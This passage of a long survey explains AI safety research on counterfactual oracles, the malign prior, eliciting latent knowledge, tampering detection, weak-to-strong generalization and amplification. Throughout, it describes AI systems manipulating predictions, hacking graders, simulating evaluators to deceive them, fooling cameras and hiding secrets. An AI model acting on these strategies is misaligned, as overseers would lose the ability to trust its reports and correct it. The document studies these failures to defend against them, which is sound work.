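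*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with the kind of diagram that Everitt and co-authors used to analyse feedback tampering. The oracle's reward depends on a world in which nobody reads the answer, so it has no incentive to influence the real world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model world that the oracle uses for planning.

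Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, its profit rose to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions, but not on those that people read.

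A counterfactual oracle therefore predicts what will happen if people don't get its answer. This prediction is useful for warnings, since people who learn of a coming disaster want to prevent it. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after everyone has read the forecast. The oracle also needs questions whose answers someone can check after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they must try it in the cases where the answer is erased.

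### Asking what each action would lead to

People choosing between actions could ask an adviser for a separate forecast for each one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how this can fail. In its example, the adviser knows that action A has a 50 per cent chance of success and action B a 25 per cent chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so higher (less negative) scores are better. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker picks B, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

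Hudson proposes asking two advisers for forecasts and subtracting each one's score from the other's. Steering people towards a predictable action then brings no advantage, since it makes the task easier for both. An adviser gains only by being more accurate than its rival, so it can raise its score by correcting the other's lie. The main theorem, which assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities, shows that in equilibrium a decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each action will choose the best action. In a toy environment, this kind of training improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

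### Several oracles at once

Random erasure can fail when people consult more than one oracle. Suppose two firms each train a counterfactual oracle to predict the profit of the company that would otherwise make 6. Each firm erases its oracle's answers at random, but when one answer is erased, the other is nearly always still public. The first oracle therefore learns to predict 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the second oracle's answer, and the second learns the same about the first. If both start at 6, their answers rise to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually settle at 10.5. Erasure was meant to prevent this kind of self-confirming prediction, but it fails here even though each oracle learned only from cases in which nobody read its own answer.

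Using the same coin for both oracles would solve this, because both answers would be erased together. But the firms would have to know about each other's oracles and coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar problem within one organisation. After an erasure, its staff must not put the same question to another oracle, because the first would then have a reason to predict the effects of the second's answer.

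### What random review leaves unsolved

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai points out that counterfactual oversight and counterfactual oracles use the same training method. An erasure means that someone has selected a case for training. The correct answer must come from a source that the oracle's output cannot influence, so a human reviewer may see the question but not the predicted verdict.

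He also objects to calling such oracles safe. When conditions change, an oracle may behave very badly before further training can correct it. The oracle may also be unable to predict a person exactly, and its approximation could resemble a person with inhuman values. For example, it might reproduce a reviewer's manner and reasoning but leave out their concern for someone who will be harmed.

Someone hostile may also take control of the training signal later. If an oracle predicts that an unfriendly government will seize the reviewing office and decide which answers were right, its best prediction of future verdicts is whatever that government will approve. The oracle could start giving such answers before the takeover and so help bring it about. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, since the answers match the verdicts the oracle predicts.

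### The malign prior argument

Dai's strangest worry is that the oracle may come to believe that its world is a simulation whose operators will tamper with the training signal. This comes from an argument that Christiano made in 2016 about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. The ideal Bayesian imitator described earlier had a prior of this kind: each possible explanation of the data is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. Christiano's argument goes as follows:

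1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Those beings discover that their universe is the kind of thing a short program would produce. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using it to make predictions.
3. Some of them want to influence that other world. They work out which predictors make important decisions and try to arrange parts of their universe so that the program's output matches what those predictors observe.
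4. Once the predictor trusts their program, they change the output at a moment when a false prediction will benefit them.

The argument works only if such programs are shorter than the honest explanation of the data. An honest program has to simulate our universe and also locate one particular camera, or one reviewer's verdicts, within it. Christiano thinks the beings could use an output channel that is much easier to describe, such as the highest-energy events in their universe. If the hostile program is ten bits shorter, it starts with about 1,000 times the weight. More data doesn't change this ratio as long as both programs predict correctly. Random reviews don't help, because the hostile program predicts every verdict correctly until the decision that matters, which people will almost certainly not review.

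In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen, who also worked on the pessimistic imitator, disputes the third step. He argues that beings inside a program can't see which parts of their universe become its output. He describes a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The beings would face 3^80 possibilities with no evidence to favour any of them, and greater intelligence would not help them guess.

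Christiano replies that they don't need to guess correctly, because they can ignore the channels they can't control and use many of the others at once. They only need to control a larger share of the possible channels than the share that happens to read one old camera, and he is confident that they do. He also thinks that requiring a civilisation to attempt this adds little to the description, less than seven bits even if the probability of an attempt is only 1 per cent.

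Other researchers remain divided. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic writes that the argument never made sense to them. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* partly accepts it. The writer used to think that if an ideal predictor took seriously the idea that it was in a simulation, people should too, so there was no attack. But an AI and its users may have different grounds for belief. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* illustrates this with a story in which an oracle surrenders a planet to aliens because it thinks it is in a simulation built to influence oracles, while a ruined farmer asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail for that purpose.

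Nobody can compute the universal prior, so the argument doesn't apply directly to any real system. It would matter in practice if a trained predictor reasoned about who might be simulating it and acted on its conclusions.

### What the oracle learns to aim at

Training may produce a system with the wrong aim even if the training signal is sound. Dai changed his mind about this while discussing his post. He had claimed that an oracle couldn't cheat if a simple, secure program compared its answers with independently produced labels. Alex Turner objected that this program is still a physical system, which a clever enough oracle might hack. Dai first replied that the precautions at least made this much less likely.

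He then distinguished two aims that training might produce. The oracle might try to make its answer close to the label, or it might try to make the grading program report a small error. Both aims lead to the same behaviour until the oracle has a chance to hack the grader, so nobody can tell them apart by testing answers alone.

Dai soon saw that the first aim was also dangerous, because an oracle could make its answer match the label by changing the label. Developers would need an oracle that minimises its error while acting as though it couldn't influence the label. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could produce one.

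The participants also asked whether an oracle might sacrifice accuracy now to make later questions easier. One of them imagined a training method that scrambles the whole network after every failure and otherwise leaves it alone. Over time, this would favour networks that act in ways that make their later success more likely. The same person later retracted this argument as applied to common training methods, which adjust a network to do better on the current case, though it may still apply to evolutionary methods.

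Dai briefly considered whether ordinary training might get stuck on a far-sighted oracle, but decided this was unlikely because training would gradually reduce any concern for later cases that made the current answer worse. Another participant was less confident of this, because a system that learns to plan ahead within a task may naturally continue to do so after the task ends. Hudson likewise lists generalisation as one way a predictor could start to influence outcomes, even if it was trained only on historical data that it could not affect.

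### An imitator that asks for help

Random review selects decisions regardless of their risk. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a system that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. It ranks possible models of the person by their probability given the person's past actions. It considers each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, the system considers more models and is therefore more cautious.

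Like the pessimistic imitator, the system then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the person to choose. In this invented example, the system imitates an engineer and takes two models seriously.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance that the system acts alone |
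|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave them | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.8, so the system asks the engineer 20 per cent of the time. If Model 1 is correct, the system will never delete the backups, even though Model 2 allows it. Under the same rule, as long as the true model is among those the system takes seriously, a false model, even a hostile one, can make the system ask for help more often but can't make it do something the person never would.

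The guarantee requires that the true model be among those the system starts with. If w is the true model's starting probability, the chance that the system ever stops taking it seriously is at most α/w. The number of requests also has a limit. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ qₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Requests must become rarer because the sum over an unlimited future is finite. This holds even if the world never resets after a mistake, whereas earlier theory assumed that the learner could keep starting again. Another theorem shows that events that are unlikely enough when the person acts remain unlikely when the system acts, assuming the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

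The guaranteed limits on requests for help can be extremely loose. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. The system started with 531,441 models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start with equal probability, the formula's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests. A run of 32,768 steps could not come near that number, so the limit is no use for estimating how much help this system would need.

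The limit also grows quickly as the true model's starting probability, w, gets smaller. Since α must be smaller than w, making w ten times smaller makes the limit about 10,000 times larger. Observing the person before the system acts can help if many wrong models make different predictions during that time.

Developers would also have to choose α without knowing w, which Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating. They acknowledge that in many real settings no computer model will match a person exactly. They think a close approximation might be enough if it rarely does anything dangerous, but their theorems don't cover that case.

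## Honest answers versus predicted human answers

A system that perfectly predicts a reviewer's verdict is still limited by what the reviewer can see. Developers could try to get around this limit by asking the system what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded.

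### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI operates the devices. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast footage people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the footage would look perfect.

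To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft. The developers therefore add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

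Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents as true into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Both report that the diamond is gone when the camera shows the theft. If the thief fools the camera, the direct translator still reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

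Labelling mistakes make the human simulator score higher than the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 clips and get 990 right. A perfect direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. If people label every clip correctly, the two reporters score the same.

### Two models of the same world

Christiano traces the problem to a mismatch between the person's model of the world and the AI's. Let ω be the camera footage. The person's model contains possible histories s, a probability P(s) for each, and a rule O(s) for what the camera would show. The AI's model has its own versions, s′, P′ and O′, and its histories may describe atoms where the person's describe diamonds and thieves. A translation c turns the AI's histories into the person's. For a question q, the reporters compute

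Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Answer is the rule that turns beliefs about what happened into a reply. The direct translator uses the AI's model to work out what probably happened, then translates the result using c. The human simulator uses only the person's model, so it gives wrong answers when the footage would mislead the person. It doesn't need c, so it may be simpler to learn than the direct translator if c is complicated.

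Translation also loses information. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the person's does not, the best translation may be "Alice is ill." Christiano at first expected such losses to be a severe problem. He had earlier worried about plans that people couldn't understand however they were explained. An AI might, for example, build tiny machines that no human concept describes. He later tentatively concluded that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences people do understand, such as losing control of their own decisions.

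On this view, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked, as long as the AI honestly answered plain questions about the results. In the vault example, they could reject the plan if the AI said the diamond would be gone, even if they didn't know how the thief would fool the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for honesty only on questions with clear answers, and leave borderline cases aside.

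### Better training examples

ARC's researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. One researcher would propose a training method, and another would look for a plausible situation in which it produced a dishonest reporter. They rejected the method if they found even one such situation, however unlikely.

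Eliciting Latent Knowledge first looks for training examples that a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person would answer, would get wrong. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would pass this test and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

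People could also learn more physics with help from AI assistants, perhaps trained through amplification or debate. The researchers assumed that these methods work perfectly and still found a counterexample. Ordinary training may discover facts using much less computing power than any process that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less computing power to train than an AI that could explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that needs only slightly more computing power than training the AI without it, so the assistants might run out of computing power before people understood everything the AI had represented.

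A third proposal, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People would adopt the new model and use it to label the footage. In the worst case, though, the best model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and people would have to work out for themselves how it relates to what they care about.

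### Penalising the human simulator

Better examples did not ensure that training would produce the direct translator, so the researchers looked for a penalty that would favour it when both reporters fit the data. The table lists their main proposals.

| What developers penalise | Why this might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation becomes more complex as the AI's model grows, but the human model stays the same size |
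| Computing time | The predictor has already done most of the direct translator's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the questions used in training |
| Use of the predictor's later calculations | The predictor can work out that a theft happened before it works out all the footage | It may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the footage, so almost any predictor will do | The reporter can recognise the intended predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
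| Inconsistent answers across situations | A human simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | The reporter can compute answers that pass every check people know how to make |

To see how the complexity penalty fails, suppose (with invented numbers) that a human simulator always takes a million bits to describe. A direct translator for a small AI might take 100,000 bits, so the penalty favours honesty. For a much larger AI with less familiar concepts, the translator might take ten million bits, and the same penalty would favour the human simulator.

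The third row of the table is less obvious. A robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond for ever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is compromised, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

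The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The same footage of a diamond can come from a safe vault or a robbed one. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a human simulator says "yes" in both cases, while a direct translator says "yes" only for the safe vault. But a reporter could vary its answers without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

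None of these counterexamples shows that dishonesty is likely. Christiano and colleagues thought penalties on computing time were more promising than the rest, because choosing the training questions cleverly might give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage. In 2021, Christiano estimated a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

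### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised part of this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the kind of causal diagram that Everitt's team used to study feedback tampering. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer. Under suitable conditions, a capable enough system is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers seems a sensible way to train honesty.

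The theorems concern systems that score as well as possible on the training objective under every change of conditions. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every such system ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of simple programs as working or broken. A system trained on those labels could learn to recognise either working programs or programs the engineer would approve. The difference would appear only when a program had a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

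This second theorem applies to any training method that doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others. It therefore doesn't cover methods that choose between them, for instance by penalising complexity or inspecting a network's internal calculations. The theorem also doesn't show how often the bad outcome would happen. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the result holds even without the mismatch that ARC considered central. They don't propose a solution of their own.

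### Detecting tampered measurements

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* pursues the narrower aim of distinguishing forecasts in which the diamond stays in the vault from forecasts in which someone tampers with the cameras. Several sensors agree for the same reason as in simple, well-understood cases when the diamond really is there, but for a different reason when someone has fooled them all, and this difference may be visible inside the network.

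*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of test problems. The simplest consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one, and include the word "Diamond" when printed. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock remains in the vault, and altered code fakes the other two readings.

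The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 trusted programs, which were free of measurement tampering, and 20,000 untrusted programs without true labels. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, tampering had made all three measurements falsely indicate success. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

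One of their better methods looks for traces of failed tampering. If only some of the measurements show a diamond, an attempt to tamper with them probably failed. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise such cases, then used it on programs where all the measurements agreed.

Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. The other three sets were harder:

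- In stories about an AI with a profit target that may deceive its auditors, looking for traces of tampering worked best but was far from perfect.
- In an artificial puzzle about edited texts, the same method helped but fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels.
- In judging whether a program was correct when it had passed all its tests, no method improved much on the baselines.

The last two sets contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, which may explain some of the difficulty. But in another way the tests were easier than the real problem, because no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

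### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a network still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models in total. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, the error was to accept a sum if the first digit of the answer was one too high, as in 12 + 15 = 37.

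The researchers trained probes only on questions for Alice and then applied them to questions for Bob. Probes on the middle layers of the networks usually still indicated the right answer, whereas a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have repeated Bob's errors. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between the floor (an AUROC of 0.53) and the ceiling (0.87), which gives an average AUROC of about 0.79. Results varied a lot by subject, and for science questions this method recovered only 40 per cent. A separate anomaly detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

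These numbers are encouraging, but the set-up probably helped. Each model had to answer correctly for Alice, so training favoured keeping a representation of the right answer. Bob's errors also followed simple rules. A system that had learned to simulate its evaluators everywhere might not show such a clear contrast between truthful and untruthful contexts.

### Weak teachers and strong students

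In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human evaluator with a small language model. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model could copy the mistakes, as a human simulator would, or use the labels as hints about a task it could already do better than the small model.

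"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how much of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels is recovered by a strong student trained on the teacher's labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the model trained on correct labels scores 90 per cent, and the student scores 75 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Training on a weak teacher's labels worked much less well for reward models, the task closest to RLHF. No technique helped consistently across language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling.

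Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real oversight may be harder than it was in their experiments. Their strong models had probably never learned to imitate the mistakes of small models, whereas future systems will have detailed representations of how people behave. The strong models had also read text by people who could do these tasks, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

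*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend on how good the weak teacher is, and advises stopping training before the student overfits to the teacher's labels. This fits the theorem about predictable mistakes. An imperfectly trained student can be more accurate than its teacher, but if the teacher's mistakes are learnable, a student that matches the labels perfectly will reproduce those mistakes.

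### Honesty experiments since 2025

More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing her gender. An AI auditor then tried various techniques to discover the secret. Many beat simple baselines, and the most effective was to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which doesn't require access to the network's internal activity.

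*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models as a more natural test than models in which researchers planted the secrets themselves. Its materials include pairs of answers to questions about hidden goals, each with a deceptive answer and a rewritten one that admits the deceptive instructions.

Other researchers train the model to report on itself. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and co-authors at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with a confession, a separate account of where it had broken its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. The method depends on the confession reward being easier to earn by admitting a fault than by hiding it.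 *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the same model to report what the first leaves out. This persona shares the model's internal states, so it might have access to knowledge that an outside observer would have to decode.

Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity can also work well in controlled tests. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors set such a detector to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

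*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, the model sees evaluators of varying quality and learns what each would reward. After training, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could bring out knowledge that no real evaluator has, but only if the model generalizes correctly to an evaluator that wasn't in its training. The model might instead answer for an imaginary expert with the same blind spots as the real evaluators.

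### Whether truth is easier to learn

Optimists expect ordinary training to favour a reporter that answers honestly over one that predicts human answers. The vault's predictor has to keep track of the diamond anyway, so reading off its location seems easier than simulating a person's reasoning about the footage. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise this way. John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions also lends some support to this view. He suggests that neural networks tend to form certain concepts that are relatively easy to elicit, and "the diamond is in the room" could well be one of them.

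The probes in the Alice and Bob experiment support this view, since they followed the truth even though predicting what the model will say would have fitted their training data equally well. The strong students that outperformed their teachers also support it.

In the stories about deceptive AIs, however, some probes trained on trusted examples did worse than chance because they tended to rate fake successes above genuine ones. Mallen's team also tried two methods that search for truth without labels, by looking for features that change when a statement is negated. These recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 and 36 per cent when trained on questions for both characters. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the network, which may not be truth.

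Language models are a special case because they learn by predicting what people write. This already requires a detailed model of human beliefs, so predicting a human's answers may take very little extra computation. As AI systems come to represent the world in less human ways, translating what they know into human terms may become more complicated, while human beliefs stay about as easy to predict. Honest answers could therefore be easier to learn than predicted human answers for today's models but lose that advantage later. This is hard to test experimentally, because researchers can score a method only on questions whose answers they already know.

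## Amplification, in which AI assistants help the human overseer

Amplification is meant to help human evaluators judge tasks that would otherwise be too hard for them. The evaluators split a hard question into easier ones, give these to AI assistants, and combine the answers into a judgement. A new model then learns from that judgement, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They designed it for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as setting economic policy, where it could take years to see whether a decision worked.

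### The training loop

Let H be the person and X the current model. Amp(X) is H working with several copies of X. The developers run four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
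3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of X.
4. X learns to give the same final answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into ones that X can handle, and X learns to copy H's answers to the harder questions too. Amp(X) stays slightly more capable than X throughout.

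AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, learned in a similar way, by training a network to match the results of a search that used the same network. The rules of a game determine who has won, but in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and weighs the replies. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this approach doesn't require modeling a person's errors, but if H weighs the replies badly, X learns to do the same.

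### One question through two levels

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. The table shows part of such a comparison, with invented figures for a tram line and a network of bus lanes.

| First-level question | Second-level questions and answers | Answer passed back up |
|---|---|---|
| Which design costs less? | Construction? Tram 900 million, buses 300 million. Maintenance over 30 years? Tram 600 million, buses 900 million. Roadworks? Tram three years, buses six months. | The tram costs 300 million more and causes longer disruption. |
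| Which design is more useful? | Peak demand? 9,000 passengers an hour. Capacity? Tram 12,000, buses 7,000. | Only the tram can carry everyone at peak times. |

The person at the top sees only the last column and decides whether carrying everyone is worth the extra money and disruption. That decision is a value judgement, and X is meant to learn such judgements as well as the factual estimates.

In each round, H splits a question only once, because X has already learned to answer the parts. The trained model doesn't have to reason by splitting questions and may find a quicker way to reach the same answers.

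### Humans consulting HCH

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which the model simply learns to imitate its amplified self. Suppose every round of imitation were perfect, and let M₀ be the person working alone. Then

M₁ = Amp(M₀), M₂ = Amp(M₁), M₃ = Amp(M₂), …

M₁ is a person who can consult copies of themselves, and M₂ is a person whose copies can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten subquestions, an answer from M₆ takes the work of 1,111,111 people. The limit of this sequence is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH" and satisfies HCH = Amp(HCH).

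HCH is another counterfactual judgement, the answer a person would give if they could put subquestions to copies of themselves who could do the same. Nobody could assemble this tree of copies, just as nobody could run the centuries of deliberation in Christiano's earlier definition of good values. But each person in the tree might work for only an hour, on a task that real people can do. Developers can watch someone do that task with the current model's help, so they have real data in every round. They can never compare the final model with HCH itself, however.

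The method works only if hard questions can be split into parts that a person can handle, errors do not build up from one level to the next, and training preserves the model's intention to help.

### Whether hard questions can be split

Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often do better than individuals, even though their members compete and disagree. Copies of a model would have no such conflicts, and they could work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel. X still has something to learn from the copies even if dividing the work is very inefficient, for example if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one.

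Their experiments used five toy tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict where an item will be after up to 63 moves. To find an item's position after eight moves, the overseer asks where it will be after four, and then where an item starting from there will be after four more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions or combine answers, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting. However, a short program split the questions in place of a person, so these results don't show whether people can split questions that matter.

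Ought, a research non-profit, ran trials of "factored cognition", in which human participants worked on small parts of a problem without seeing the whole. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how far natural tasks can be split as an open question, citing Ought's work from 2020.

Wu and colleagues tried summarising novels, a task that is easy to split, at least mechanically. A program cut each novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then groups of summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People rated each summary against only the text it was made from. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read the whole book to make it.

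For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 per cent received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small hints of love or resentment can also disappear because each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if together they are a major theme of the book. Judging whether a long plan is deceptive may be similarly difficult, since the evidence could be spread over many harmless-looking steps.

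### How errors build up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 separate parts, all of which must be right, and an assistant gets each part right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The table shows how checking and repetition change this toy calculation.

| How each part is answered | Chance that a part is wrong | Chance that all 100 are right |
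|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 1% | 37% |
| One assistant, and a checker who catches nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority vote of three assistants with independent errors | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority vote of three assistants who share half their errors | 0.5% | 60% |

In the last row, all three assistants get the same 0.5 per cent of parts wrong, so voting cannot correct those errors. Adding more assistants with the same shared errors could not raise the chance of success above 61 per cent. If the assistants shared all their errors, the chance of success would stay at 37 per cent however many there were.

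Christiano calls the process of combining unreliable answers into reliable ones "reliability amplification". If 15 assistants are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, as reward models with shared pretraining did, so asking more copies the same question helps less than reaching the answer by a different method.

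Errors built up in the book experiment. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single step. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on a small part of it, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggest that training was difficult partly because each round changed the summaries that the higher levels worked from.

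### Keeping the intention to help

Well-meaning assistants can produce a bad result together. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's plans that he endorsed as reasonable, describes an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants decides that this requires more views, and another group, which doesn't know the purpose, raises the number by counting every view three times. Christiano agrees that a large organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned.

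Christiano therefore wants training to preserve what he calls corrigibility. The FAQ describes a corrigible assistant as one that tries to help and is also extremely cautious about whether it is really helping, so it asks when unsure what its overseer would approve of. Christiano suspects that this attitude has a simple core that people could teach to an AI. He also expects corrigibility to correct itself, because a somewhat corrigible assistant would want to become more so. He would be far more pessimistic about the plan if these intuitions were wrong.

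In addition to imitation, the plan has the overseer and a team of the old assistants rate the new model's work after each round. They also occasionally audit its reasoning in depth and penalise it heavily for anything subversive. The new model should be more capable than each old assistant but less capable than the whole team, so that the team can detect its tricks. An audit works only if the new model explains its reasoning honestly, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

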